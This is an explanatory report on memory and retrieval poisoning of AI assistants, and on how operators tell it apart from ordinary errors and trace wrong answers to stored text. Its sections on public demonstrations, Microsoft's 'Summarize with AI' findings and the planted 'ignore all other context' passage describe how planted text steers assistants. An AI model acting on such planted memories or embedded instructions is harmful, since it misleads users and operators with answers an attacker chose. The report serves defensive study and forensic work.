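A BBC technology reporter misled several public chatbots with a false article that contained no instructions. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, citing a contest that did not exist, and put himself first. Within 24 hours of publication, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. He adds in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, reprinted in Namibian Sun, that Claude was not fooled and that the other chatbots sometimes noted that the ranking might be a joke. The answers were as absurd as a typical hallucination, but the chatbots had reported the page accurately.

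These were all demonstrations or experiments, but Microsoft (2026) found companies using a related method commercially, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. In links seen in email over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 real businesses. All of the requests used instructions, and the most aggressive tried to store complete marketing copy in the assistant's memory.

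Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many assistants later gave biased recommendations. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance executive who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted memory is hypothetical.

| Case | Did the attacker's text instruct the model? | Ordinary error it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot names a false chief executive | No | Hallucination |
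| Chatbots repeat the hot-dog ranking | No | Hallucination |
| Copilot gives false bank details | Yes, alongside the false details | Poor retrieval |
| Gemini gives the attacker's account | Yes | Poor retrieval |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Yes | A preference the model learned in training |

### Delay, missing records and narrow alerts

A poisoned memory may have no effect until the user asks about a related subject. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with six models, in new conversations that included the false memory but not the document that planted it. The system retrieved the memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Someone who checked the assistant by asking a few random questions would usually find nothing wrong.

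When the system retrieved the memory for a related request, the models acted on it in 42% to 89% of cases. The most effective memories resembled useful background, such as a preference or a step in the user's workflow. The model could follow one and still appear to do what the user had asked, so the user might see only a completed task.

The researchers also retried attacks that had already worked, this time on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These success rates are not typical because the researchers had picked attacks that worked. The experiments also don't show how long a false memory lasts, since the researchers started a new conversation instead of waiting for weeks of ordinary use to rewrite the memory store.

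A long delay before a memory causes trouble doesn't prove an attack, because ordinary memories can also cause trouble late. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, concludes that stored information that is harmless in its original setting can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely.

If a log keeps only questions and answers, the operator can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a planted record or a hallucination. The log will show that the assistant answered 15, but not whether it had retrieved a record with that number. Repeating the question later may not help, since the memory may have changed.

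The system's answer alone was not enough for Garg and colleagues to classify errors in their benchmark, so their judge, a language model, also read the correct answer, the retrieved memories and everything else in the store. When a fact was missing altogether, the judge still could not tell whether the summariser had lost it or the storage step had failed to save it. That would have required a record of the system's internal steps.

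SecureWorld reports that the effect of ConfusedPilot, an attack on assistants that search company files, can persist after someone deletes the malicious content. An operator who deletes a suspicious file and still gets the wrong answer might conclude that the file was harmless or that the system had failed to update.

Security alerts often look for instructions. To find recommendation poisoning, Microsoft suggests searching for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". The requests Microsoft found all contained such wording, but this search would not have found the false file in the Copilot demonstration or the hot-dog article, and an operator might rule out an attack because there was no alert. Microsoft's sample searches also cover one week, or up to 30 days if the operator changes the setting. In its hypothetical story, the executive had clicked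 the button weeks earlier, so the search could miss the link.

None of these studies observed operators diagnosing real failures. Operators probably often mistake poisoning for an ordinary error, since the two share symptoms and records are missing, but this is an inference.

### How much a clue should count

In most systems, ordinary errors probably far outnumber poisoned answers, so an attack may still be unlikely even when there is good evidence for one. For example, if 0.5% of a system's wrong answers come from poisoning, then out of 10,000 wrong answers, 50 are poisoned and 9,950 are ordinary errors.

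Now suppose an investigator finds that the record behind an answer came from an outside web page and repeats the user's question almost word for word. If this is true of 50% of poisoned answers and 1% of ordinary errors, the clue is 50 times as likely in a poisoned answer as in an ordinary error.

| | Poisoned | Ordinary | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
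| Wrong answers with the clue | 25 | 99.5 | 20% |

The calculation is the same as for a detector's precision, with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so an investigator only needs to estimate how many times more likely the clue is with an attack than without one. A probability of 20% justifies a closer look at the record, but if the operator treated every answer with this clue as an attack, about four in five of those judgements would be wrong.

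A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 93%. But clues are often not independent. For example, a record that repeats the question will also rank unusually high in the search, so finding both clues is only slightly stronger evidence than finding one.

The symptoms in the first table are much weaker clues than this. In Hu's experiments, even the best compressor dropped the caveat in 36% of ordinary notes. If an attack always removed the caveat, its absence would be at most 1 / 0.36, or 2.8, times more likely under attack. That raises the probability of an attack from 0.5% to only 1.4%.

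A clean result from a security screen can be just as uninformative. Karunanidhi's screen let through nearly everything, false or genuine, so a clean result was about equally likely either way. An operator who assigned a probability of 0.5% before the screen should still assign 0.5% after it.

The result depends as much on the starting probability as on the clue, and the 0.5% is invented. With the same clue, a starting probability of 0.1% rises to about 5%, and one of 5% rises to about 72%. An operator could reasonably start higher for a question about which bank account to pay than for one about playlists, because a false answer about the account would profit someone.

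### Blaming an attacker for an ordinary error

Investigators can also blame an error on an attack that never happened or that had little to do with it. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suggested that the network was publishing the claims so that chatbots would pick them up, a tactic called LLM grooming.

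*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites to data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search returns whatever exists. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to such sites, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). In the terms of the first table, a data void is closer to poor retrieval than to a planted record.

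Thirteen prompts are too few to settle the matter, and the two tests used different questions. Each explanation may also be true of some of the answers. Lawfare distinguishes between chatbots repeating a falsehood because it has already spread widely and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. The distinction affects the remedy. An operator can fill a data void by adding reliable sources, whereas an attack is a reason to block the attacker's sites and look for other planted pages.

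An agent that saves its own answers can make many copies of a false record, so finding hundreds of copies of "15 playlists" in a memory doesn't prove that someone flooded it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, simulated agents that answered from a store and wrote their answers back to it. Most runs ended with the false records either greatly diluted or making up nearly the whole store, and neither outcome required further false text from outside.

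These simulations began with false records that the researchers planted, and the agents read records chosen at random. When the search ranked records by similarity instead, the share of runs in which false records took over changed by 50 percentage points. The results therefore show only that the number of copies of a false record is poor evidence of how many times someone attacked, not how often false records take over in real assistants.

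A source label can also lead an investigator to accuse an innocent person. In Zenity's demonstration, Copilot's answer led back to the employee who had written the false file. An employee who shares a file containing an honest mistake leaves the same trail, so the operator needs evidence beyond the label to establish intent.

A wrong diagnosis can also leave the real fault in place. Suppose the user deletes five playlists and tells the assistant, but the memory system fails to replace the old total of 20. If the operator decides that an attacker planted the 20, they may delete that record and block the channel it came through. The assistant will then stop giving the old total, but the system will fail again the next time the user corrects something. If an attacker did plant the record and the operator blames a missed update, correcting the number leaves the attacker free to plant another.

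## Tracing a wrong answer back to the stored text

An investigator can often find the stored text that caused a wrong answer by rerunning the system without the suspect text. The order of the steps matters because deleting a suspect record or letting the agent keep working changes the memory and may destroy evidence.

1. Save the index, the full prompt, the model's version and its settings.
2. Run the saved prompt again to see whether the wrong answer returns.
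3. Remove retrieved records, singly and in groups, and compare the answers.
4. Follow the responsible record back to the event that wrote it.
5. Find everything the system derived from that record.

### What to save

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a suitable log. For every answer, the system saves the ranked search results, the records that went into the prompt and their positions in it, the complete prompt, and the answer. The log must list the records in the prompt because software may cut the search results to fit, and the model can't have read a record that was left out.

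*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, describes a fuller record called execution provenance, which is a graph of everything an agent did in a run. Some nodes are pieces of information, such as a web page, a memory or an answer, and others are steps, such as a search or a memory write. The edges record how the nodes are related. Influence and support have separate edge types because a false memory can cause an action without being good evidence for it. The survey found that few works report logs that reveal later tampering. If an agent can edit its own log, an attacker who controls the agent could erase the entry for the web page.

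A copy of the index matters most when the agent keeps rewriting its memory. It may matter less for large document collections. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added ten relevant texts per question between the wrong answer and the investigation. Their tracing system, RAGOrigin, still found essentially all the planted texts and flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones.

### Replaying the answer and removing records

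The first replay uses the saved prompt unchanged. Models usually choose words partly at random, so one run proves little. If 19 of 20 runs give 15 playlists, the probability of that answer is about 0.95. If no run gives 15, the log is probably incomplete or the answer was a rare result of that randomness.

The next replay leaves out all the records. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the error probably comes from its training. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tried this check on 100 wrong answers per dataset that systems gave without any attack, and it identified 97% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often an investigator would dismiss a real attack because the planted text matches a wrong answer the model already gives without the records.

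If the answer depends on the records, the investigator can measure how much each contributes. Let $R$ be the retrieved records, $q$ the question and $w$ the wrong answer. The effect of a group of records $S$ is the fall in the probability of $w$ when the group is removed:

$$E(S)=P(w\mid q,R)-P(w\mid q,R\setminus S)$$

Suppose the search returned three records saying 15 and one saying 20. With invented probabilities, the tests might give:

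| Records removed | Probability of "15" | Effect | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | – | 15 |
| Any one false record | 0.97 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Any two false records | 0.90 | 0.08 | 15 |
| All three false records | 0.01 | 0.97 | 20 |
| The true record | 0.99 | −0.01 | 15 |

Removing one false record at a time has almost no effect, as with masking single words, so the tests have to include groups. Four records form 15 possible groups, but 15 records form 32,767, which is too many to try. One practical shortcut is to group the records by the answer they support and remove a whole group at a time. Another is to give the model each record by itself, in which case each of the three false records would produce "15".

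Tests on planted texts suggest that removing one text at a time works poorly. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested AttriBoT, which estimates the effect of each such removal, on Natural Questions with five planted texts per question. It missed 33% to 52% of the planted texts and flagged 30% to 47% of the harmless ones. They attribute this to its reliance on a single measure, but five texts that can substitute for one another would also produce this result.

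Some attacks need several texts at once. In one example, the first text says that Tim Cook runs Apple in 2024 and Sam Altman in 2026, and the second tells the model to answer only for 2026. Neither text does harm alone, so removing either one stops the attack.

Removing a record from the saved prompt is also a different test from deleting it from the index and searching again. After a deletion, the new search retrieves another record in its place, and that record may change the answer. It is therefore better to use the saved prompt to find the cause and a new search to check the repair. If a fourth false record had ranked just below the cutoff, the new search would retrieve it and the assistant would still answer 15.

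### Tracing systems for large collections

A tracing system starts with a complaint, whereas a detector that measures token influence runs before an answer is released. Tracing requires the user's question and the wrong answer. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin also need access to the whole collection and the system's own search, but not to the internals of the retriever or the answering model.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics. Its goal mirrors the attacker's goal in PoisonedRAG. Given reported questions $q_i$ and wrong answers $t_i$, it looks for a set of texts $\mathcal{D}_p$ to remove from the collection $\mathcal{D}$ that solves

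$$\min_{\mathcal{D}_p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(q_i;\ \mathcal{E}(q_i;\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{D}_p)\big)\ \text{matches}\ t_i\Big)$$

Deleting the entire collection might well achieve this, so the false-positive rate matters as much as the formula. The system approaches the goal in a loop:

1. Retrieve the top k texts for the question.
2. Give a language model the question, the wrong answer and one text at a time, and have it judge whether the text leads to that answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore what it knows about the subject.
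3. Set aside the texts it labels as poisoned and search again without them.
4. Stop when k texts have passed.

Largely the same researchers built RAGOrigin, which relies on measurements instead of a model's judgment of each text. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and cuts the ranking into blocks of k texts. The system then answers the question from each block in turn, and a second model checks whether the answer matches the wrong one. The search stops once half of the blocks tested fail to produce the wrong answer. For example, if the first five texts give the wrong answer, "15 playlists", and the next five give "I don't know", RAGOrigin examines those ten.

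It then gives each text three scores. The first is its cosine similarity to the question. The second is how well a small model predicts the words of the question after reading the text. The third is how well the model predicts the wrong answer $r$, with tokens $r_1,\dots,r_n$, from the question $q$ and the text $u$ alone:

$$G(u)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(r_j\mid u,q,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$$

RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and splits the texts into two groups with K-means. It labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

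Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared the two systems on five question-answering datasets with 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each. Attackers planted five texts per question. Five of the attacks were meant to produce a false answer, and four were meant to make the model refuse to answer.

| Attacker's aim | Tracing system | Planted texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Attack success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
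| False answer | RAGForensics | 0–7% | 2–13% | 0–5% |
| False answer | RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–3% | 0–1% |
| Refusal | RAGForensics | 36–88% | 0–5% | 55–97% |
| Refusal | RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–3% | 0% |

RAGOrigin's advantage is largest against attacks that cause refusals. Against the two versions of PoisonedRAG, which are closest to instruction-free poisoning, RAGForensics missed at most 1% of planted texts and flagged 2% to 7% of harmless ones.

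The percentages cover only the texts RAGOrigin selects for scoring. On Natural Questions, about a third to a half of those texts were planted. If RAGOrigin scores five harmless texts per complaint, a false-positive rate of 3% means losing one harmless text for about every seven complaints. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with about 1.3 seconds for an ordinary answer. Calls to GPT-4o mini cost at most $0.0004. RAGForensics took about as long and cost about as much.

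### One passage that three detectors missed

Zhang, Xin and colleagues use one planted passage to explain why other methods fail. The passage repeats the question being asked, which is how elephants are connected to Gajabrishta, then instructs the model to ignore all other context and reply only that it can't provide false or misleading information.

| Method | What it looks for | Why it missed the passage |
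|---|---|---|
| Embedding norm | An unusually long embedding, which can result from tuning a text to the retriever | Nobody had tuned this text, so its embedding had a normal length |
| Perplexity | Text that a language model predicts badly | The passage is fluent |
| Model judge (RAGForensics) | Text that leads to the wrong answer | The judge read the passage as a restated question with a standard disclaimer |

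All three of RAGOrigin's scores were high. The copied question raised the first two, and the passage raised the third by making the refusal much more probable. The example is weaker evidence about passages that state false facts, because this passage contains an obvious command that a simple pattern list might have caught. The thresholds for norm and perplexity were also very lenient, since each was the highest value among 1,000 clean texts.

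RAGOrigin's scores may not distinguish poisoned text from a genuine but outdated playlist record, which would also be close to the question, on the right subject and likely to produce the wrong answer. K-means always forms two groups, so RAGOrigin would label some text as poisoned even if nobody had attacked. An attacker can exploit this by reporting a correct answer as wrong. If someone reported "20 playlists", for example, the system would probably select the true record for deletion. Zhang, Xin and colleagues therefore recommend that a person check reports.

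### Finding the words inside a record

A long record may contain one false sentence among many true ones. RAGCharacter, the system in *Needle-in-RAG*, narrows the search to a few characters by repeatedly hiding part of the saved prompt and replaying it.

1. Find the highest-ranked record that contains the wrong answer, hide those words and replay. If the answer changes, stop.
2. Otherwise, hide up to five whole records, one at a time, and choose the one with the largest effect.
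3. Hide up to five sentences in that record, one at a time, and keep the best two.
4. Try up to 12 shorter phrases, within those sentences where possible.
5. Halve the best phrase up to six times, keeping a part that still changes the answer when hidden.

In Cui and Liu's example, the model has to name the capital of Australia. One retrieved record correctly gives Canberra, another states that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a third states that Sydney is the capital. The model answers Sydney. Hiding the third record has the largest effect, and the later steps narrow the search to the false claim in that record.

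The method needs the saved prompt and the ability to run the model, but not the correct answer. An easy case takes one extra model call. A full search takes roughly 30, and the system may repeat it for up to three rounds, keeping the records it has already found hidden. Three rounds could be enough to find the three false playlist records, but if an attacker planted five, the search might end before finding them all.

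The tests covered Natural Questions and MS MARCO, five attacks and six models. Cui and Liu report that, of the methods compared, theirs had the best overall balance between finding the planted words and not marking harmless ones. They measure how well a method finds planted text by dividing the number of characters that are both marked and planted by the number that are marked, planted or both. If the planted text has 40 characters and the system marks 30, of which 20 are planted, the score is 20/50, or 0.4. Their false-positive rate is the share of marked characters that were not planted, which is a third in this example, so it can't be compared with RAGOrigin's false-positive rates.

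### Finding the event that wrote the record

The next step is to find out how the record got into memory. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for locating memory failures in general, without assuming an attack. Developers add tracing statements to the memory software, which then records every operation with its inputs and outputs. These records form a graph that can show whether a failure began when the system extracted a fact, updated it, retrieved it or answered from it.

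Suppose an assistant correctly recorded in May that a user had 20 playlists. In June the user said that 15 of them were for work, and the system wrongly changed the total to 15. The later search and answer steps worked properly, but the answer was wrong because they used the changed total. MemTrace looks for the earliest decisive faulty operation, which is a faulty step that has no faulty steps before it and whose correction would lead to the right answer if every later step worked perfectly. In this example, that operation is the June update.

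To find that step, a language-model agent first searches the original messages for those most relevant to the question and the correct answer. It then follows their contents through the graph, starting with the earliest, and checks each operation until it finds the fault.

Deng and colleagues tested MemTrace on 160 failures from four memory systems. With GPT-5.4, it named the right type of fault in 54% of cases and the exact operation in 38%, though the rate for exact operations ranged from 8% to 66% across the memory systems. A version that searches a text log instead of following the graph found the operation in 46% of cases. It used about 0.3 million tokens and took one minute per failure, compared with 1.9 million tokens and four minutes for the graph version. At these rates, an investigator should check the suggested operation by hand.

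In an attack investigation, such a graph can reveal an innocent explanation, like the June update. It can also connect the record to the web page or message it came from, unless a summary removed the link. But MemTrace needs the correct answer and assumes a single fault. It begins with messages relevant to "20", so it could overlook a web page that says 15. An investigator who has already identified the false record should start there and work backwards. And if the memory writer accurately copied a false page, there may be no faulty operation to find.

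### Finding copies and derived records

The operator can also follow the same graph forward from the false record to find what was derived from it. A note from a web page may have gone into a weekly report, then into a summary, and then into new memories of what the assistant told the user. If the operator deletes only the note, the next search can still return the report. The operator should set aside the note and everything derived from it, keep copies as evidence, and rebuild any useful items without the false claim.

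An attacker may also have planted separate records that no graph connects. Investigators can look for these by searching for a distinctive string from a known planted text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied Poison Fountain, a service that gives AI companies' crawlers plausible text and code containing deliberate errors. They found that string searches fail when a service writes new poisoned content for each request.

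In a collection of 2,000 responses, 98% were unique. More than two thirds of the 322 checked by hand contained errors, but each confirmed error appeared only once in the whole collection, so searching for one could find only the document it came from. The strings that recurred were mostly genuine text, such as licences and real function names. Searching for invented names also failed, because a detector built from half of a code collection flagged 61.5% of the real names in the other half as invented.

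The researchers instead used the records of Common Crawl, a public web archive, which list each page's source address. Common Crawl had captured the service's output 14 times, and all 14 documents were different.

This study concerned training data, but an attacker with a language model can just as easily write each false memory from scratch. In that case, the operator could search for everything from the same account or web address. A search by meaning may also help when the planted records, such as 15 playlists, all make the same claim. Poison Fountain's errors had no common claim to search for.

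### Cause, falsity and intent

An investigation may reach three findings, and each needs its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| This text caused the answer | Replays of the saved prompt in which removing the text, alone or with its group, changes the answer | The text ranked first or contains the same number |
| This text is false | A reliable outside source for the right date, such as the count in the user's Spotify account | The text conflicts with another record, or a user complained |
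| Someone planted it to mislead | The original writer's identity, how the text got in, and signs of purpose or coordination | The text is false and caused the answer |

Any of these can be true without the others. An old playlist count can cause a wrong answer even though the user wrote it honestly. A planted record may be false but cause no wrong answer because it is never retrieved. The planted post recommending SkyCast could be entirely true and still mislead the agents that read it.

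RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter label the texts they find as poisoned, but they mainly provide evidence that those texts caused the wrong answer. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, and it must concern whoever first made the claim rather than the agent that copied it into memory. A verified login shows which account wrote the text, but the account may be stolen, or its owner may have believed the claim.

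When several records agree, their timing can help show whether they were coordinated. Suppose that within ten minutes, three new accounts each save a differently worded note giving the number of playlists as 15, and none of the accounts has written about anything else. That suggests coordination, especially if the notes also copy the user's usual question. But a faulty synchronisation program can write three wrong records within a second, so the investigator has to check whether the notes all came from one program or one source. Access logs might show that the accounts share an owner, and earlier versions of the notes might show that someone adjusted the wording until the search returned them.
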